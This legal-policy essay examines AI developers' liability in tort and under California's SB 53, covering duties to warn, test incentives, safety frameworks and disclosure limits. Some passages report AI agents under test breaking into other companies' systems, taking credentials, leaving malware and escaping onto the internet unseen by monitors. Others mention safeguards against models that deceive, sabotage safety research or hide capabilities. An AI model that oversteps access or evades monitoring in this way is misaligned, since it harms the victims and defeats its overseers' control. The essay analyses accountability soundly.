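The law is less settled on whether the developer must contact someone else about a particular user. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he did so, and that nobody told them (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). In another suit, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Lior suggests that even adult users might have to name an emergency contact. A general test result would not require the developer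 to contact anyone about a particular user, since it does not show which user is in danger, but it makes ignoring a flag harder to justify.

### A model that helps with a dangerous task

Suppose a test shows that a model gives real help with making a biological weapon. Anyone could be a victim, but the public could do little with a warning, and a detailed one might tell criminals which model to use. Reasonable care therefore mostly means strengthening safeguards, restricting access or delaying release. The developer should still warn businesses that deploy the model, so that they can add protections, and authorities that can prepare for an attack. If a different test reveals a flaw in someone else's software, the developer should privately tell the software's maker, which can fix it.

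Courts may disagree about whether a developer is liable for what a criminal does with its model. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a third party's misuse usually relieves a company of liability only if the company could not have foreseen it. A developer whose own test demonstrated the misuse can hardly claim it was unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from claims over foreseeable misuse, and they might treat AI developers the same way.

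The duty becomes more plausible when the developer learns about a dangerous user. OpenAI suspended Jesse Van Roostelaar's account in June 2025 but did not alert the police, because it saw no evidence of an immediate risk. In February 2026 she killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a California case, a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but failed to warn the people named in his chats (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). A judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked, but the order did not settle whether the company should have warned her.

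OpenAI disputes that it has such a duty. When it was sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, November 25, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss the amended suits.

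### An agent inside another company's system

The case for a warning is strongest when an agent under test has entered another company's system, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in 2026. The developer created the danger and can identify the victim, and the victim can act on a warning. The developer should tell the victim at once which systems the agent entered and when, what it copied or changed, which passwords or keys it took, and whether it might still have access. The developer should also warn anyone who downloaded malicious software that the agent left behind.

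Negligence covers testing as well as selling, so it doesn't matter here whether the model is a product. van der Merwe and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model under test writes a computer worm that escapes and damages machines around the world. They think the developer could be liable for failing to contain it. Under the Restatement, people whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must also take reasonable care to limit that risk, even if they did nothing wrong at first.

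The main legal uncertainty is whether negligence law covers the victim's losses. It readily covers injury and property damage, but often not purely financial loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court barred businesses that had lost only income from suing over a huge gas leak. A hacked company might face the same objection if the agent only copied its data. A developer that has seen an agent escape but doesn't know where it went may have nobody specific to warn, in which case its first duty is to stop the test.

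### Does liability reward not testing?

A developer that tests its model for dangers creates evidence that can be used against it in court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), Ford had sold the Pinto even though its own crash tests showed that the fuel system was vulnerable in rear collisions. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. If knowing about a danger makes a developer more likely to be held liable and increases the damages, a cautious lawyer might advise against an optional test. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. This is especially worrying because society relies on developers to find those risks.

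The usual answer is the "should have known" standard. Suppose a new test costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw. The flaw would cost $10 million to fix, or cause $100 million of harm if left unfixed. Testing and fixing would cost $3 million on average.

- If only actual knowledge counted, skipping the test would cost the developer nothing.
- If courts always held it to what the test would have found, skipping the test would cost $20 million on average.
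- If victims could prove only one time in ten that a reasonable developer would have run the test, skipping it would cost $2 million, and would again be cheaper.

The standard therefore works well for established tests but badly for tests that nobody has invented yet. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer would struggle to explain why it skipped a test that its competitors run. But a new kind of danger may be detectable only with a new test.

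A second answer is that testing is part of reasonable care, as *Borel* held. Skipping a test can then be negligent by itself, while a record of careful testing helps the defence. Ford got into trouble for what it did after the tests, and a developer that finds and fixes a flaw is usually better off than one that never looked. This answer is less persuasive when the developer can't fix the flaw. If a test reveals misalignment that nobody knows how to remove, the developer must either delay a valuable model or release it with a documented danger.

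Lior sees the same problem with monitoring users, and expects courts to reject deliberate blindness as an excuse. They probably would if a company switched off a working monitor to avoid knowing, but it is much harder to prove that a company failed to build one for that reason. Both answers also concern testing more than publication, since a developer can test carefully and tell only the people it must warn. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to liability rules can fully solve the problem, and that government bodies or independent experts must ensure that developers investigate properly. That seems right, because a testing requirement means developers can't choose not to look.

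### A model bill to make AI models products

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, offered state legislatures a model bill called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would treat frontier models as products, even when companies deliver them as a service, and developers as their manufacturers. A developer could not escape liability by arguing that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

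The bill would also make skipping tests riskier. Courts would have to consider whether testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. For at least six years, developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and records of decisions to release a model despite known risks. If the records were missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. In the example above, this would raise the victim's chance of proving that the developer should have run the test.

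The first objection to the bill is its use of product law. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it gives more weight to a model's benefits to people other than its buyers, and because general-purpose models don't fit rules centred on consumers. When a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, he would let the victim take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. That would help a company whose systems an AI agent had entered, even if the developer had kept no useful records.

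The bill is also very broad. Its definition of a frontier model has no computing threshold and covers models that work in at least two areas and could, without human control, cause severe psychological harm, so a small chatbot company might qualify. The bill also treats harmful outputs as products, which exposes it to a First Amendment challenge because courts generally refuse to apply product liability to words and ideas. Although it penalises missing records, employees could still write vague ones to avoid giving future plaintiffs a damaging memo.

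The bill's rule on warnings would do little for bystanders, whom it doesn't mention. It covers a failure to give distributors, deployers and end users the warnings they need to avoid harm. A company whose network an agent entered during a test would still have to rely mainly on negligence claims, which the bill preserves.

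## When does a published safety policy bind the company that wrote it?

Under most American law, a company can lawfully depart from its own published policy. It becomes liable if a sentence in the policy was false or misleading, if it made the promise to someone who can enforce it, or if a statute requires it to follow the policy. California's SB 53 is such a statute, but it covers only one document per company, and the company chooses that document's wording.

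### Five kinds of sentence

Safety frameworks contain descriptions of current practice, promises, statements of intention, opinions and aspirations. The examples below come from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, and Anthropic's voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Kind | Example | Company | When the general law can make the company liable |
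|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | "Access is tightly managed, environments are continuously monitored, and independent assessments validate effectiveness" | OpenAI | The statement is untrue or misleading |
| Promise | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Anthropic | The company never meant to keep it, or somebody has a contract that includes it |
| Intention | "We intend for our Risk Reports to be direct, candid, and informative" | Anthropic | The company had no such intention |
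| Opinion | "OpenAI believes that these risks may be best addressed through system level mitigations" | OpenAI | The company did not believe it or had no reasonable basis for it |
| Aspiration | "OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity" | OpenAI | Almost never |

Descriptions of present practice carry the most risk, because they can be false on the day the company publishes them. OpenAI (2026) announced its governance framework on May 28. By then, some of its agents had escaped onto the internet during tests that its existing monitors weren't watching. A regulator could cite these facts to argue that the sentence about continuous monitoring was false. OpenAI could reply that the sentence comes from a passage about protecting models and data from theft, and doesn't describe how the company monitors agents during tests. A court would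 have to decide how a reasonable reader understood it.

To prove that a broken promise in a safety policy was fraud, a plaintiff has to show that the company never meant to keep it. A contract claim usually fails too, because someone who reads a policy on a website gives nothing in return for it. A business customer can avoid this problem by having the developer write the policy into their contract. Consumer law is stricter if the company leaves a promise on its website after it has stopped keeping it, as the FTC's cases on privacy policies show.

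A company's statements of intention and opinion are claims about what it thinks, so its internal messages can disprove them. Anthropic writes that it will "strive to avoid" lowering its safety goals merely because it can't reach them. It could miss every goal and still keep its word if it really tried.

Aspirations are usually puffery, but a sentence's grammar doesn't settle whether it is an aspiration, a description or a promise. OpenAI's "We build for safety at every step" is an aspiration even though it is in the present tense, because no test could show it to be false. OpenAI also uses the present tense when it writes that if a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, "the model is not deployed" without further safeguards, but this works as a promise about every future model.

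### What courts have made of corporate codes

No court has yet ruled on whether a developer's safety framework misled anyone. The closest precedents are investor lawsuits over companies' codes of conduct and their statements about workplace safety.

Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had broken the company's code of conduct, partly through inaccurate expense reports. Investors argued that the code had misled them about how the company's leaders behaved. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2017. It called such codes inherently aspirational, because they set out how staff should behave and don't assure outsiders that everyone complies. It also pointed out that SEC rules effectively make listed companies adopt a code, so if every breach could amount to fraud, companies would face liability for a document they had little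 choice about publishing.

The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. In 2016 regulators found serious failures and stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Investors sued, but the Second Circuit threw out their suit in 2019. The court described statements in Cigna's code of ethics as "a textbook example" of puffery and found the company's claims about compliance too tentative and generic for investors to rely on.

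Investors had more success suing the coal company Massey Energy. An explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had published an injury rate that compared well with the rest of the industry. The investors alleged that the rate was false. In 2012 a federal judge let the case proceed, and it later settled for $265 million.

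BP promoted a new safety management system after a deadly refinery explosion in 2005. Investors sued BP after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers. They alleged that BP had described the system as operating in the Gulf of Mexico without disclosing that it did not cover contractor-owned rigs such as Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas dismissed many of their claims but allowed some about the safety system to go forward.

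The two pairs of cases differ mainly in whether the company had stated a checkable fact about its own operations, such as its injury rate or whether a safety system covered a particular rig. Context also mattered, because Massey and BP were reassuring investors about a danger that had already killed people at their sites, which gave investors more reason to take their words seriously. The rulings for the investors came early in the litigation, so they don't show that either company committed fraud.

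OpenAI's statement that it implements "appropriate" safety measures resembles Cigna's claims about compliance. Anthropic's statement that it will share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees is far more precise, because anyone with the distribution list can check the number.

### How SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Before this law, a developer that skipped a test required by its own policy had usually broken no law unless it had also misled somebody. Now the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a developer doesn't follow its framework, without finding a customer who read the document or proving that the company meant to deceive. This provision is easy to overlook, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier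 Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) omits it from its list of failures that carry a penalty.

The Hewlett-Packard ruling will therefore give developers little help in California, because the law that requires them to publish a framework also requires them to follow it.

SB 53 also changes the legal force of each kind of sentence in a framework. If a framework describes how the company tests its models, the company must follow that description for its next model. A promise becomes enforceable even if the company sincerely meant to keep it. If the company states an intention, it must make a genuine effort to carry it out. Opinions and aspirations remain almost impossible to enforce, because a company can hardly fail to comply with a belief or a mission.

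The law is only as strict as the developer's own policy, which the developer may change. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore relax a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and explain the change a few weeks later. But a developer that has already broken a rule can't excuse the breach by changing the rule afterward.

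Enforcement also gives companies a reason to write vaguer rules. In 2024 Anthropic admitted several small failures to follow the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the failures posed minimal risk, extended the deadline to six months, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. If an SB 53 framework had contained the same deadline, missing it by three days could have been a violation, though SB 53 ties the size of the penalty to severity. A company's lawyers would probably advise it to leave such deadlines out.

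### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires models with High cybersecurity capability to have safeguards meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put the safeguards in place before release.

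OpenAI answered that the framework required the safeguards only for models that combine High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and its internal experts' judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and relied on approximate ones.

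The Midas Project replied that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, so the company could not be sure. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Because the rule is ambiguous, a court would hesitate to fine OpenAI for choosing one of two plausible readings. But OpenAI's position is weaker because it wrote the rule and announced the reading that suited it in the same document it used to launch the model. If that reading narrowed the framework, it was arguably a material change, which SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish and justify as such.

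According to the system card, OpenAI also had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High for cybersecurity, but treated it as High as a precaution. It did not take the same precaution for autonomy. OpenAI can argue that its autonomy tests gave positive evidence that the model fell short, whereas its cybersecurity tests were inconclusive. The strength of that argument depends on how reliable the autonomy tests were, which outsiders can't easily judge.

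The complaint has had no public outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), an early October press release, describes an inquiry into Hugging Face and other cybersecurity incidents but does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex. The state's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own policies but relies on laws that predate SB 53. Nobody yet knows whether a court would defer to a developer's reading of its own framework, which may be the most important open question about this part of SB 53.

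Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He summarized the law as requiring only that a company adopt a plan of its choice, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

### Why companies now write two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic now each publish one framework for regulators and another that sets out their own approach to safety. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its equivalent in May 2026, about three months after the Midas Project's complaint.

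| Document | Role | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code of Practice | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
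| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Its framework under SB 53 and other laws | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; sabotage and loss of control |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Its voluntary policy | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |

Some of the differences have ordinary explanations. For example, the EU Code requires companies to assess harmful manipulation whether or not they consider it a priority. The legal documents also apply to models that the statutes define partly by computing power. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on such thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise notes that its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, not as SB 53 defines it.

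The separation lets a company experiment in its voluntary policy without risking a fine each time a plan fails. It also lets the company put its most demanding promises where SB 53 probably can't enforce them. Anthropic says on its transparency page that its compliance framework is for SB 53 and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Its promises about pausing development are in the voluntary policy.

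If the Midas Project complained about a similar release today, it would first have to find a breach of the governance framework. That would be harder, because OpenAI describes most of the framework's levels for loss of control as "exploratory" and likely to change, and it promises "appropriate" safeguards. The Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework still counts, because OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI would answer that it named only the governance framework as its framework under SB 53.

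A voluntary policy is still subject to SB 53's ban on misleading statements and to the general law on deception. California could act against Anthropic for falsely describing its present safeguards in the Responsible Scaling Policy, but would have a much weaker case if Anthropic merely failed to carry out a plan announced there.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was once the best-known promise in the field. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised that it would train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe only if its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The promise did not depend on what other companies did, although Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy.

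Anthropic replaced that promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits the company to delaying a model in only two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research:

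- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

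If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic admits it often won't know whether one of these situations applies. The duty to delay may seldom arise, because it depends on clear or strong evidence about other companies' secret work.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, a company might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models on its own. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found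 that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

Anthropic also argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

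In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI broadly accepts that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. It also notes that the new policy's transparency measures still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

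The critics' concern seems justified, because a firm promise is most useful when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to be hardest. But the change reduced Anthropic's legal risk, because a company that leaves an unconditional promise on its website while doubting that it can honour it comes close to misleading its readers.

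Version 3.1, from April, made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too, and that it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic described this as a clarification. It has used that freedom, for example when it delayed training a new model to improve security, but outsiders cannot enforce a provision that only permits a pause.

Anthropic has also revised the definition of "highly capable". In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Since July, Anthropic's models qualify if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If AI systems would normally become nine times more powerful in a year by some measure, doubling the pace would make them about 81 times more powerful. Anthropic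 would not count a dramatic speedup from AI if other factors slowed research enough to leave overall progress unchanged. It says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. That aim is sensible, but the duty to delay depends on a definition that Anthropic can rewrite, and it did so twice within five months.

### How the Risk Reports changed

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers Anthropic considered, its test results, its safeguards and their effectiveness, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report.

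Anthropic greatly limits its legal risk by promising either to keep its practice in line with the safeguards its reports describe or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. If a safeguard lapses, Anthropic can still keep this promise by saying so, possibly months afterwards. But a later disclosure does not make up for a description that was already false when published, as with the biological filters that weren't running for contractors.

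Anthropic has since changed the rules for these reports in several ways:

- **Outside review.** In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Otherwise the policy requires such a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.
- **Cut-off date.** Since July a report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication.
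- **Internal models.** Version 3.0 covered those that posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Version 3.4 covers them only if their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report.
- **Redactions.** Anthropic must now disclose that it has removed something from the public version.
- **Staff access.** At least 200 employees must see the full report. Previously all staff with regular clearance did.

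The Trust's new powers and the rule on redactions make the reports easier to trust, but the narrower coverage of internal models and the smaller readership reduce the number of people who could notice an omission. Anthropic attributed the smaller readership to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. It also publishes a Roadmap with a separate set of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Readers can see whether Anthropic meets these goals, but it hasn't committed to meeting them.

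### What OpenAI agreed with California

OpenAI made some promises to California that the state can enforce. In October 2025, OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated mission as well as profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the agreement with California.

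According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, the two states obtained 20 concessions. One that the campaign considers especially important is that the new corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls the corporation can also order protective measures, and it can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

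These terms are more binding than a policy on a website, because OpenAI gave them to a state official in return for not opposing the deal and can't change them on its own. But they are hard to enforce. They govern who decides and what those people may consider, but they don't require any particular test or result. To prove a breach, California would need evidence that directors had weighed profit in a safety decision, which directors are unlikely to record in the minutes. The agreement also doesn't make every sentence of the Preparedness Framework a contractual promise to the state.

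### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

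Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, to name the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks. The scores rate only the documents, so a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. Some of the vagueness reflects real uncertainty, such as Anthropic's difficulty in telling whether its models had crossed a biological threshold. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

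But numerical limits and pausing thresholds are also the commitments a regulator could most easily enforce under SB 53. If a developer's framework names no capability level at which it will pause, the developer can't violate the framework by continuing. A company with a low score may therefore face less legal risk than one that commits to more.

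## What may a developer keep back, and who can check?

A developer can usually keep the technical details of a bad result from the public. It can rarely use its reasons for doing so to justify skipping a legally required report to a regulator. Outsiders who doubt those reasons have to rely on regulators, employees and auditors to check them.

### Five reasons for silence

| Reason | What the developer may withhold | For how long | What a regulator must still get |
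|---|---|---|---|
| It would help attackers | The method of attack | While the danger lasts | A plain account of any reportable event |
| Another company must first repair a flaw | The flaw and how to exploit it | Until the repair; by custom, often up to 90 days | The same |
| It is a trade secret | Information that is valuable because competitors lack it | As long as it stays secret | The same, in confidence |
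| The investigation is unfinished | Conclusions it has not reached | Until the reporting deadline | The facts known so far |
| Lawyers directed the work | Legal advice and communications made to obtain it | Indefinitely, unless the company gives up the protection | The underlying facts |

A developer may not make a false statement for any of these reasons. For example, it may keep a new jailbreak secret, but it may not continue to advertise that nobody has bypassed its safeguards.

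The risk of helping attackers usually justifies withholding the attack method but not the test result. Knowing that a filter failed in 40% of tests helps a criminal far less than having the prompts that defeated it. California's incident report is consistent with this distinction, because developers have to give only a few basic facts and what the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as "a short and plain statement" of the event.

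No general American law requires someone who finds a flaw in another company's software to tell the maker, or to wait for a repair before publishing. Security researchers follow a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and publish once a repair is available or an agreed period has passed. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally allows 90 days. A developer whose model finds a flaw during a test can publish the model's score at once and name the software later.

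Training methods easily qualify as trade secrets. Knowledge of what failed can also qualify, because it would save a competitor the cost of repeating the mistake. A test score does not qualify if it is merely embarrassing.

An unfinished investigation is a poor excuse for not telling a regulator. The California deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours, set out in Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, apply even if the developer has no final explanation yet. OpenAI's slow track for complex cases has no timetable, but it governs only what the company publishes voluntarily.

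Involving lawyers gives a developer only limited protection from having to disclose test results. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A tester who knows that a monitor failed can't make the failure secret by telling a lawyer. A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One relied on this rule to withhold a security firm's report that its lawyers had commissioned. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Routine safety tests are even harder to present as legal work, because a developer's own framework calls for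 them.

### What a developer may black out

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish, but only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years. The state does not automatically receive that information, though the Attorney General could demand it in an investigation.

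A developer may not keep back information because it is embarrassing. Nor may it do so because the information is covered by attorney-client privilege, since a company can waive its own privilege and so breaks no law by publishing.

These rules leave a large gap for test results. A developer has to publish only a summary of its risk assessments and their results, so it can leave out a test without making a redaction that readers would see. If the omission makes the summary misleading, it violates SB 53's separate ban on misleading statements, but someone has to discover the omission before the ban can be enforced.

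Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has its own redaction rules for the company's voluntary Risk Reports, and they are looser than SB 53's in some respects. Anthropic may redact confidential business information that is not a trade secret, or anything it has promised a business partner to keep confidential, and it describes its list of grounds as incomplete. It only "aims" to justify each redaction briefly, but it promises without exception to disclose that each redaction exists.

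Unlike SB 53, Anthropic's policy also provides for a check on the redactions. An outside reviewer receives the report with only the redactions needed to obey the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights, then publishes a view on whether the public redactions were reasonable and whether they hide anything relevant to the reviewer's disagreements with the company. The policy requires this review only in limited cases. An outside reviewer could have tested Anthropic's decision, criticised only by one of its own models, to remove a whole incident from its August report.

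### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

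SB 53 probably did not require an incident report. Finding a mathematical weakness in a test injures nobody and does not deceive the developer, so it is not a critical safety incident. The findings might belong in the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, but only if the companies assessed them as a catastrophic risk.

The public knows there is a problem but not exactly what it is. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three government bodies announced on December 2 that the discoveries affected some systems in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. Some companies know more than the public. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said his firm had been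 briefed but could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

Anthropic had published earlier findings that put nobody's systems at risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which it published in July, describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. In November the company showed a group of outside cryptographers and the government its draft papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newest encryption standards. It published the papers on November 30, explaining that their attack was impractical at the key sizes people use.

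The main argument for withholding the December findings is that defenders need time. A software company can often repair a flaw in weeks, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect to finish replacing it even in their own systems until the first half of 2027. Spies are also storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so publishing the method could expose old messages. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) defends waiting and blames the alarm in November on commentators who speculated before the lattice papers came out.

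Others blamed the secrecy. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes Elliot Glazer, who accused Anthropic and everyone else who had kept the lattice findings quiet of causing "unnecessary panic". That complaint is reasonable for papers that endangered no working system, but much weaker for the December findings, which concern systems in use.

Secrecy has other drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat, and businesses that were not briefed can't tell which of their systems to replace first. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that hackers could steal the findings from the AI companies. The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers urged developers to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. Much of that information would help defenders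 without giving attackers a method.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time. She opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. Khaleej Times, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), interprets the companies' joint statement as a sign that they are continuing it.

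Based on the published facts, the companies seem right to withhold the method for now. Their reasons for withholding the dates are less clear. The dates might reveal something about how fast their models are improving, but without the dates, outsiders can't judge the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

### Can a state force a developer to speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The most relevant case for California's AI rules is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2024. X, formerly Twitter, challenged a state law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and on what they did about such posts.

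Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can fairly easily require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. The court held that the reports on content were not commercial speech, because they made a company express a view on contested political questions in categories the state had chosen. It therefore applied strict scrutiny instead, which requires the state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The law probably failed that test, and California later agreed not to enforce the disputed parts. The court suggested that the state could have asked for less, for example whether a company moderated a category of posts, without making the company define that category.

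A duty to publish test facts should therefore be legally safer than a duty to publish opinions. "The model attacked security systems in 56% of runs" is a fact about a test, while "The model poses an unacceptable risk to society" is a judgement on which experts disagree. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a rule that made online businesses assess in writing how their services might harm children. California argued that these assessments would stay confidential, but the court did not accept that confidentiality removed the constitutional problem. SB 53's confidential summaries could face a similar objection.

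SB 53 is easier to defend than either of those laws. It lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds, and mostly requires them to describe assessments they have carried out under their own frameworks. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger reason for compelling speech than making content moderation more transparent is.

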